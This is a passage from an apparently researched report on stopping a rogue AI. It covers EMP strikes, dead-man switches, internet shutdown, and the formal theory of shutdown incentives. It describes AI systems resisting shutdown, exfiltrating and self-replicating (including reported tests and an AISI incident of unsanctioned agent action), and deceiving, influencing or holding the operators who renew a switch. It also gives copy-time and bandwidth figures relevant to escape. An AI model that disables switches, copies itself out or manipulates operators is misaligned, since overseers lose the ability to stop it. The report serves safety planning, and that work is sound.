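Most places would receive far less than the peak E1 field. In one example from Savage and colleagues, the average over the exposed area was 10.4 per cent of the maximum. If the maximum were 50,000 volts per metre, a data centre exposed to the average field, with 20 decibels of shielding, would have about 520 volts per metre inside. A ten-centimetre conductor there would pick up about 52 volts, which might crash a machine but would be much less likely to destroy it.

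### Hawaii in 1962

The best-known evidence of the effects of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) comes from Starfish Prime, an American test in 1962. A 1.4-megaton bomb exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific, about 1,400 kilometres from Hawaii. On the islands, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, and some street lights went out while others came on. A microwave telephone link failed, and the pulse damaged a radio transmitter used in a scientific experiment.

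Later analysts estimated that the street-light circuits would fail at about 14 amps and calculated that the pulse had induced 140 amps. Even so, the effects on Hawaii as a whole were fairly minor.

Savage and colleagues warn that this offers little reassurance. Hawaii was near the edge of the exposed area, where the field was far below the maximum, and it had no long transmission lines. Its equipment relied on vacuum tubes and heavy electromechanical relays, which tolerate much higher voltages than modern chips.

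The Soviet Union held similar tests over land the same year, and they did more damage. Power-line insulators broke, and a buried communication line failed more than 600 kilometres from the point below the explosion. Diesel generators, which data centres use for backup power, also failed.

### The 2019 grid study

In April 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, published a three-year study of how a HEMP would affect the American transmission grid. EPRI (2019) combined laboratory tests with scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to Power Magazine, the study found that a burst could damage grid electronics and cause a regional voltage collapse, but did not support predictions of a national blackout lasting months or years. In a separate assessment of E3 alone, EPRI estimated that a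 collapse might cover several states or more, and found no scenario in which the whole national grid went down.

The study only partly shows what a HEMP would do to a country. It considered a single burst, according to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from EEI, the utilities' trade association. EPRI's Randy Horton said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that the study covered only the transmission system, whereas a HEMP "would hit everything".

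The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF, 2019) thought the EPRI study was too optimistic. It argued that EPRI's testing method produced significantly lower failure rates for protective relays, and that the study's scenarios placed the explosions where they would not produce the strongest fields. It also objected to the study's implication that serious effects require megaton weapons. Savage and colleagues support the last objection, finding that a bomb's yield has little influence on the peak E1 field.

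Vermeer reads EPRI's experiments as showing that buildings and surge protectors can limit the damage even in strong fields. EPRI tested power-grid equipment, so the results don't give a failure rate for accelerators, but large computing sites also have metal walls and surge protectors.

### RAND's four conditions

Vermeer asked whether the United States could use HEMP as a last resort against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He studied HEMP because one country could carry it out alone, at short notice and perhaps with global effect. He concluded that it would be viable only if four assumptions all held.

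**The pulse would have to do enough damage.** The damage depends on shielding, surge protection and the direction of each cable, and Vermeer sees no practical way to determine it without setting off a real HEMP. He suspects that the buildings of large computing sites, probably the main targets, protect their contents better than most. Damage to the grid might stop the AI instead, but not quickly at a site whose generators still worked.

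**Covering a large area would take many weapons.** A single burst can affect more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometres, at that strength would take about 80 bursts, which is within his range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

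These estimates are rough, since Vermeer worked out the area of strong field from a diagram by Savage and colleagues. The bursts would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the next pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. Vermeer thinks there could be enough weapons to target a small number of places, such as all the data centres in one country. But anyone who knew where the data centres were could also try to cut their power.

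**The attack would help only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people.** People would lose electricity, communications and computers that they might need to fight whatever was left of the AI. An AI with shielded kit such as robots, or with backups, might end up in a stronger position than its opponents. If large computing sites are as well shielded as Vermeer suspects, the pulse could do more harm to clinics and pumping stations than to the AI's hardware.

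**Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire.** To them, the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could try to explain the launch beforehand, but this would undermine HEMP's main attraction, which was that one country could act quickly without negotiating. Governments that trusted one another enough to permit nuclear explosions over their own territory could probably agree to shut down their own data centres instead.

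Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. If the targets are known and the effect doesn't need to be global, he expects other measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region, to work better and do less harm.

### The scope of RAND's conclusion

The paper also examines an internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI programs that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He considers the specialised programs more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all preventing one.

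This conclusion applies only to measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. Vermeer left out air strikes and high-powered microwave weapons because they seemed hard to use on that scale. He also deliberately left out local measures, including cutting the power to data centres, though he says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. His pessimism therefore doesn't extend to a power switch in a single data centre, provided that the AI has not yet spread beyond it.

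## Copies that the switch does not reach

A dead-man switch or self-destruct device acts only on the equipment its owner has fitted it to. A model is a file that can be copied, so it can keep running in another building after the switch has worked. Erasing an encryption key can make backups in other buildings unreadable, but it doesn't affect copies saved without encryption.

### Where else a model may be

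Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out. A developer can most easily stop the copies at its own sites.

| Where the copy is | Who could stop it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's other data centres | The developer | Every site needs its own switch |
| Backups | The developer or a storage company | There is nothing to switch off until someone loads the copy |
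| Clouds that run the model for customers | The cloud company | The developer doesn't control the power supply |
| Stolen weights | The thief | Nobody else may know where they are |
| Openly released weights | Each person who downloaded them | Nobody has a complete list of the copies |

The developer could use its contracts to require cloud companies to install switches on the copies they host. It could also encrypt its backups and withhold the key. It has no such control over stolen copies, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up any chance of stopping every copy of the model.

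### Fifty sites

Suppose a model runs at 50 sites, each with a switch that works 99 per cent of the time. If the switches fail independently, the chance that all 50 sites stop is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

About two times in five, at least one site keeps running.

| Number of sites | Chance that all stop, at 99% each | Failure rate each site needs for a 99% chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
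| 10 | 90.4% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1 in 50,000 |

Even 99 per cent is optimistic for a large site. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier had a 9 per cent chance of leaving at least one line live, despite having two contactors on each of its 200 lines. If one live line counts as a failure, 50 such sites would all stop less than 1 per cent of the time.

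If a single fault caused every failure (a common-cause failure), all 50 sites would stop together 99 per cent of the time, and none would stop in the remaining 1 per cent. This is better than independent failures if one surviving copy is as dangerous as 50, but it gives an opponent one fault to look for instead of 50.

Staff would often get a second chance, because they could go to a site that was still running and open its breakers by hand. If this also worked 99 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping every site would rise to 99.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the surviving copy hasn't sent itself elsewhere in the meantime, which depends partly on the speed of its network link.

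### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to send a model is simple to calculate:

copying time = size in bits / link speed in bits per second

The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending a full copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

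An hourly power switch with a run-on time of 75 minutes would interrupt the slow transfer after about 6 per cent of the file had been sent. On the fast link, the system could send five complete copies before the power went off. The owner therefore has to set the renewal interval and the limit on outbound data together. The table gives the fastest link that would still be too slow to send a full copy within the run-on time, with the same grace period and batteries as before.

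| Renewal interval | Longest run-on time | Speed limit for a one-terabyte model | Speed limit for a 27-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 4.4 gigabits a second | 120 megabits a second |
| 1 hour | 75 minutes | 1.8 gigabits a second | 48 megabits a second |
| 1 day | 24¼ hours | 92 megabits a second | 2.5 megabits a second |
| 1 week | 7 days | 13 megabits a second | 0.4 megabits a second |

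Even the 100-megabit link could transmit the large model in slightly less than a day, so daily renewal is not frequent enough to prevent a full copy. The last column is for a model with 27 billion weights, which the same link could transmit in 36 minutes.

These limits assume that the operator refuses the first renewal after the trouble starts. If operators approved renewals as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the system would run for about seven hours, long enough to send five copies at the limit for hourly renewal. A slow leak could also continue through many routine renewals. The owner therefore needs to cap both the speed of outgoing data and the total that leaves between careful inspections.

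A low cap would suit a training cluster, which has little reason to send much data out. A public service is harder to limit. If a million people were each receiving 200 bytes of text a second, the answers alone would take up 1.6 gigabits a second, almost the whole allowance for an hourly switch. The owner would have to check where the data was going as well as how much was being sent.

Monitoring outbound traffic can reveal trouble that other checks have missed. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Detection also has to be quick. A 100-megabit-per-second link could have carried six copies of the one-terabyte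 model in the six days between the end of the Hugging Face breach and the alert that led OpenAI to act.

### Tests of self-replication

A copied file does nothing until it is on a suitable computer with the software to run it. Self-replication means that a model arranges all this without human help.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models' success rate on 11 simplified tests of the skills involved rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025. It cautioned, however, that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

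Other researchers have since gone further, though still in controlled tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models with 27 billion to 122 billion weights, which anyone can download, copied themselves in full from one vulnerable test server to another. The paper points out that someone would have to disable every copy to contain such a system.

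In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across cheap household devices without a data centre. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole process reliably (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that such models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. It also expected them to spread slowly (Gupta, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, 2026).

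Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that Anthropic's post had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin's criticism is a fair judgement of the immediate danger, but if a model did spread this way, no switch in a data centre would reach the copies on household devices.

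### Keeping copies few and findable

An owner can fit switches only to machines it knows about. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and several of these measures would widen a switch's reach. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. They rate the readiness of the technology for each measure as "high" if there is no technical obstacle, "medium" if significant effort is needed, and "low" if not even a working prototype exists.

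| Measure | What it would add to a switch | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, based on manufacturers' and distributors' records | A list of the places that need switches | High |
| Chips that can prove where they are | A warning when registered chips move | Low |
| A few declared data centres | Fewer sites to stop | Medium |
| Regular inspections | A check that the register is accurate | High |
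| Security for weights | Fewer stolen copies | Medium |
| Limits on open release | Fewer copies in unknown hands | High |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Stolen weights that are hard to use | Low |

The grades are preliminary and don't measure political difficulty. Limiting open release needs no new technology, but companies that publish their models and countries that depend on them would probably resist it.

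Having fewer data centres would make a complete shutdown much more likely. Moving the work of 50 sites into five would raise the chance of stopping every site from about 60 to 95 per cent, assuming each switch was as reliable as before. But a needless stop at one site would then halt a fifth of the work.

A register of accelerators has to be nearly complete. If it missed 1 per cent of a million, no switch would reach those 10,000. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights. If each copy used 16, the missing accelerators could run 625 copies. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon, because they expect delay to make it harder.

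Restricting models to particular hardware might be the most useful measure, if anyone could make it work. If a model ran only on chips that needed licences, the dead-man switch would in effect reach every copy of the weights, wherever it was.

An appendix to the paper deals with emergencies in which a dangerous system is already out of control. The first task is to find the machines it is using. Authorities could also slow its spread, for example by requiring cloud companies and financial services to verify their customers' identities. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. But if copies have spread to personal computers, finding them may be "effectively impossible", and it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible. The paper suggests research into last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid,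 electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyber weapons.

Even a system confined to known data centres may be hard to stop without procedures agreed in advance. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that American officials could not currently cut an escaped system's power both quickly and lawfully. If the company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. On-site backup power is another obstacle. In two recent events, it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

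A useful procedure would name the person to call at each site, the switch that cuts off the batteries as well as the grid, and the court or official that can authorise the order at night. The officials and analysts in Smith and colleagues' exercise had no list of what to unplug. Vermeer argues that planning before a crisis could allow rapid local, regional and national responses, so governments would not have to rely on one drastic worldwide measure.

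### Cutting off the internet

If governments couldn't find every copy of a rogue AI, they might try to shut down the internet to stop it from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examined three ways to attempt such a shutdown.

| Target | Why it might work | Why Vermeer doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell one another where to send data | Without the largest backbone companies' routes, most of the internet would be unreachable | Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes |
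| Name servers, which turn website names into numerical addresses | American organisations run nine of the 12 operators at the top of the system, and the other three are in allied countries | Stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical exchange points and undersea cables | A few exchange points carry a large share of traffic, and cables carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links |

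Shutting down the name servers seems the most practical option for the United States, but it would probably hinder people more than software. It would also be slow, because stored records would keep working for a day. In that time, a system with a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send out 108 copies of a one-terabyte model.

A successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would still have to find and stop every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Vermeer expects severe economic damage unless society has prepared, because finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial equipment all depend on the network.

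The effect would also depend on where the copies were. A model split across many household devices would stop working if the devices could no longer exchange data, but a copy inside one data centre could keep computing. Law-abiding data centres that received their chip licences online would stop when their allowances ran out, leaving the unlicensed copy with less opposition.

The owner of one data centre could isolate it much more easily, because the building has a limited number of outside links. Those links could have their own dead-man switch with a short renewal interval, such as five minutes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry at most 375 gigabytes in that time, less than half of the one-terabyte model. Cutting the links needlessly would interrupt customers but leave the computers running, so it would be less disruptive than a power cut. However, nobody could carefully approve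 288 renewals a day, so an automated monitor would have to approve them, and any leak it failed to detect would continue.

### Hardware for a full-strength copy

Sceptics say that escaped copies would be less dangerous than their number suggests. Geo News summarises their argument: models are too large to move efficiently, and the computing power they need to operate independently would be hard to get. The argument about size is weak for a system with a fast link, which can transfer a terabyte in 13 minutes. The argument about computing power is stronger, but it depends on the model.

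*Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares how well people and AI agents analyse software, groups open-weight models by the hardware needed to run them. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Hardware needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| One graphics processor | Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Several graphics processors | Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Large-scale accelerators | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 |

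The argument holds up fairly well for the largest of these models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Running a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro requires hardware found mostly in data centres, where inspectors could look for it and owners could fit switches.

The argument is much weaker for Gemma 4 31B. It is less capable than the largest models, but a version compressed to half a byte per weight would take up about 16 gigabytes and could run on a good gaming computer. There are far too many of those computers to register or equip with switches.

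A model may run too slowly on cheaper devices to do much. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter and so a weak source, reports that Anthropic spread a 26-billion-weight model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour.

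Scarce hardware limits how many copies of a model can run, but storing a copy takes only disk space. An ordinary one-terabyte drive can hold the weights of a very large model until somebody obtains the accelerators to run it. A search that found every running copy could therefore miss a stored copy that somebody runs later.

Keeping a model closed may also give only brief protection. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart judged that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models on such tasks. But even if a developer shuts down a dangerous closed model and keeps every copy secure, others may publish a model with similar hacking ability within a year.

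## How a switch changes what the system has reason to do

A thief or a careless developer can put a model out of a switch's reach, and an AI system might do the same to avoid being shut down. Whether it would have reason to depends on its goals and on how the switch affects its chances of achieving them. A dead-man switch affects those chances differently from a kill switch because the system needs a person to keep approving it in order to keep running.

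### The coffee argument

The usual argument that a machine has a reason to resist being switched off starts from its goal and doesn't assume that it fears death. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable the switch first. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

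A system has a stronger reason to disable its switch when it expects to lose more by being stopped. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 units to a system, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will stop it first. Disabling the switch would then be worth up to 10 units of effort or risk.

Making the switch more destructive doesn't remove the system's reason to disable it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it has turned on humanity. To misbehave safely, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent AI.

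The argument applies to systems that choose actions by their expected results, and it is unclear how well this describes current AI. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems choose this way, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Experiments on how AI systems behave when they face a shutdown offer some support for the argument. In one that Conitzer cites, game-playing agents learned to avoid dying even though death only returned them to the start.

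### Designing the reason away

In 2015 researchers in California and Oxford tried to design a system that would have no reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They studied a simple case, a system with a shutdown button, and set five requirements. The system should:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
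- have no reason to stop people from pressing it;
- have no reason to press it or get someone else to press it;
- make sure that any new systems it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

An obvious design gives the system one goal for normal running and another, shutting down, for when someone presses the button. It is hard to decide how much a shutdown should be worth. If normal running is worth 100 units and a shutdown is worth nothing, the system would give up as much as 1 unit to lower the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point. If a shutdown is worth 150 units, it would give up as much as half a unit to raise that chance by one point. Soares and colleagues warn that a system that values shutdown more than normal running, if it couldn't reach the button, might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

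The incentives to prevent and to cause a shutdown cancel only if a shutdown is worth exactly as much to the system as carrying on. Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps the two values equal by adjusting the value of a shutdown whenever the system's prospects change. A system built this way won't give up anything to prevent or cause a shutdown, but Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in the technique.

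A system that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to keep the button working. In one example, a system writing software for heavy machinery on a building site would leave out the part that makes the machinery obey the button if including it took any extra effort. An indifferent system in a data centre might not sabotage a contactor, but it would have no reason to report one that had stuck closed. Carey (2017) adds, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that such a system might dismantle the button if it had some small use for the parts.

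The other fault is a kind of self-deception. Suppose the system gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 units on average. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads. Because the system values a shutdown at what it expects when the button stays unpressed, building the arm appears to be worth 10 units, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads than before. With a dead-man switch, the equivalent would be to arrange for renewals to fail whenever results were disappointing.

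Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the system would still have a reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover. They leave the problem open and stress that the button is a simple model, not a plan for real machines.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the system uncertain about its own goal. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. E[...] means the average over all the values of U the robot thinks possible. The robot has three options.

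| The robot's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | The action goes ahead | E[U] |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | A rational person allows it if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative | E[max(U, 0)] |

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either of them, so waiting is never worse than the other choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

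Neth retells an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 units to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 units on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

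Waiting helps the robot because the person's answer carries information about whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast that answer with a random failure, such as a lightning strike. Lightning is just as likely to strike when the plan is good as when it is bad, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90 units, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that its owner wants it. Booking at once is then worth 40 units, and asking is worth only 40.5.

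### Adding a missed renewal

A dead-man switch brings back something like the lightning, because a renewal can also fail to arrive by accident. This report adds that possibility to the published game in the following extension.

Let q be the chance that a renewal the operator wanted to give doesn't arrive. (In the earlier reliability formulas, q was the chance of a renewal that the operator should have refused.) A missed renewal is worth 0, so deferring to a rational operator is worth:

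(1 − q) × E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose that U is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and that p is more than one half. Acting without asking is worth 2p − 1, and deferring is worth (1 − q) × p. Deferring is better as long as

q < (1 − p) / p

| How sure the system is that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring if no renewal goes missing | Deferring pays while q is below |
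|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1/9 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1/99 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1/999 |

The more sure a system is of its own judgement, the lower the rate of missed renewals must be for it to have reason to defer. If operators miss one renewal in 1,000, as the earlier calculations assumed, a system deciding on a single action has reason to defer until it is about 99.9 per cent sure of its judgement.

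Longer jobs are more of a problem. A week-long job needs 168 hourly renewals, and the chance of missing at least one is about 15 per cent. If one miss ruined the whole job, the system would have a reason to get round the switch once it was more than about 87 per cent sure the job was worth doing.

The limit also depends on how much is lost when a renewal is missed. If the loss is m times the value of the action, the limit becomes (1 − p) / (m × p). For a system that is 90 per cent sure, a self-destruct device that raised m from 1 to 10 would lower the limit from 1 in 9 to 1 in 90, assuming that the operator can refuse an action without setting off the device. If saving the system's work automatically reduced m to 0.1, the limit would rise above 1, and the system would have reason to defer however often renewals were missed. An owner who wants the system to leave the switch alone should therefore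 make stops reversible and keep the losses from them small.

All this applies to a system that is trying to do what the operator would want. A system with a fixed goal of its own learns nothing useful from a refusal, and it has a reason to bypass the switch whenever doing so is easy and safe enough.

### People who answer wrongly

The published game assumes that the person always makes the right choice, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is often false. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They conclude that a robot's reason to defer depends on the balance between its own uncertainty and the person's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance and adds that a robot with too much uncertainty asks the person so often that it is of little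 use.

Suppose the owner in the hotel example, where values run from −10 to 90, sometimes gives the opposite answer to the one she means. Neth calculates that the assistant does better by booking without asking once this happens more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Almost all of the loss from these errors comes from good bookings that she turns down by mistake, so missed renewals alone would give nearly the same limit. This limit is much lower than the 1 in 9 in the table, although both systems are 90 per cent sure, because a bad booking loses only 5 units on average while a good one gains 45.

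Such errors can come from a noisy connection, or from people who lie or deceive themselves about what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the person in its model has no incentive to lie to the robot. In theory, that removes lying as a source of error, but not honest mistakes.

Careless approval also weakens the case for deferring. If an operator approves bad actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 per cent of the time, deferring is worth (1 − q) × (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.86) to the system that is 90 per cent sure. Deferring is then worthwhile only if q is below about 1.7 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a perfect operator. An operator who renews out of habit tells the system very little, so even a well-meaning system gains little by waiting.

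Even a perfectly rational person may lack the information to decide well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the assistant knows only which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

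| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| New operating system | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only when she has the new system, for an average of 1 unit. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75 units. The average is lower when the assistant always asks because the user can't see the code, not because her judgement is at fault.

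An operator who renews based on a summary is in a similar position. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that when the person knows only part of this, giving them more information can sometimes make the AI's best policy defer less often.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post by Freedman and Gleave, argues that repeated decisions can also lead an AI to ignore a shutdown order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the game, an AI learns what a person wants by watching and asking. Suppose the AI proposes a bad action in the first of 100 rounds and the person tells it to shut down. It does better by staying on, because it might still find a good action in the remaining 99 rounds. The post restores obedience by letting the person say "wait" as well as "stop". A renewal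 panel could likewise let the operator reject one plan without shutting down everything else.

Asking also takes time. The post describes a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug. Such a robot would be safe but almost useless, so the best policy in such a game sometimes acts without asking. Short renewal intervals similarly take up time for an AI system and its operators.

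### Systems with the wrong model

The game also assumes that the AI correctly understands how to learn what people want. In Carey's example of a programming mistake, there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI's reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, has a plus sign where it should have a minus. In half of those cases, the faulty AI takes a path that makes the person lose 50 units, whatever instructions she gives. Her average loss from the mistake is 2.5 units, more than the most she could gain from a working AI.

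Carey then gives the AI a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, however confident it is. The person can now stop the faulty version, and her best policy is worth 0.9 units on average. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the rule applies, the faulty version does so, and the average is negative again.

Carey's example supports putting the switch in hardware. People need a shutdown mechanism most when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't rely on the AI's software being correct. Contactors placed after the batteries would cut the power even if the system had completely misunderstood its operator's wishes, unless it had already found a way around the contactors.

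*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, sets out four conditions under which an AI of this kind is sure to shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of them are that the AI must know what the person can see and that the person must never request an unneeded shutdown. A dead-man switch cannot meet the latter condition, because a missed renewal is often a request for an unneeded shutdown. The proof therefore no longer rules out that the AI would resist, though this doesn't show that it would.

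Learning can also reduce the uncertainty that made the AI defer. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. A system that has studied its operators for years moves towards the bottom row of the table, whether or not it has understood them correctly.

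A more optimistic result comes from Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. His design gives the AI five aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. No amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch, which directly addresses the heavy-machinery problem. The proof covers a mathematical agent, and somebody would still have to train a real system to have those aims in that order. Soares and colleagues had also warned that a system told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste valuable resources checking it repeatedly.

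### The value of an operator's consent

A system with a kill switch benefits if the operator is absent, cut off or dead, whereas a system with a dead-man switch needs the operator to keep acting so that the switch doesn't trigger.

| What happens | With a kill switch | With a dead-man switch |
|---|---|---|
| The operator dies or loses the connection | The system keeps running | The system stops |
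| The operator believes a false report that all is well | It keeps running | It keeps running |
| The operator gives in to a bribe or a threat | It keeps running | It keeps running |
| Someone forges the operator's signal | It stops, if the forgery is a stop command | It keeps running, if the forgery is a renewal |

The dead-man switch removes the system's reason to attack or isolate the operator, but gives it more reason to influence the operator. In Armstrong's scenario, the person with a finger on the detonator was one of three possible targets, but when a system needs new consent every hour, the person who gives it may become the main target.

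A single lie wouldn't keep the system running for long. If each hourly renewal gave the operator an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering the deception, the system would have about a 1 in 6,400 chance of keeping it up for a year. But an operator who trusts the system, or whose job depends on keeping it running, may not look closely at any of the year's 8,760 renewals. Lasting influence over one person is therefore far more useful to the system than a clever trick, and it might look like good service from outside. Requiring several people to renew would give the system more people to win over.

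Owners can make this kind of influence harder to build up by rotating operators at short notice and making sure that nobody's pay depends on avoiding stops. The drawback of rotation is that a new operator knows less about how the system normally behaves.

The dependence also gives the operator power over the system. A rogue employee might threaten to withhold a renewal unless the system did something harmful, and a system with a strong reason to keep running might comply. Any off-switch makes such threats possible, but a dead-man switch creates a new opportunity for one every hour, when the renewal is due.

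### A reason to keep people alive

The same dependence offers some protection that a kill switch does not. If a system has reason to keep running, and only a living person can renew its permission, it has reason to keep that person alive and able to respond. It would also have reason to warn of a fire in the control room or repair a broken link to that room.

However, this protection covers only the few people who can renew the switch. They must be alive but don't have to be free, so a prisoner pressing a button every hour would be enough. The protection disappears if the system can forge renewals, bypass the switch or continue through copies elsewhere.

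AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, describes a much wider dependence on people that exists without any switch. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the knowledge needed to run that supply chain is unwritten and held by engineers in different parts of the world.

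AI Impacts considers several replies. An AI might work out how to do all this work itself, but it would be risking its survival on untested skills. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, but it would need a great many of them, spread around the world. Finally, an AI without long-term goals might not care about its survival, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

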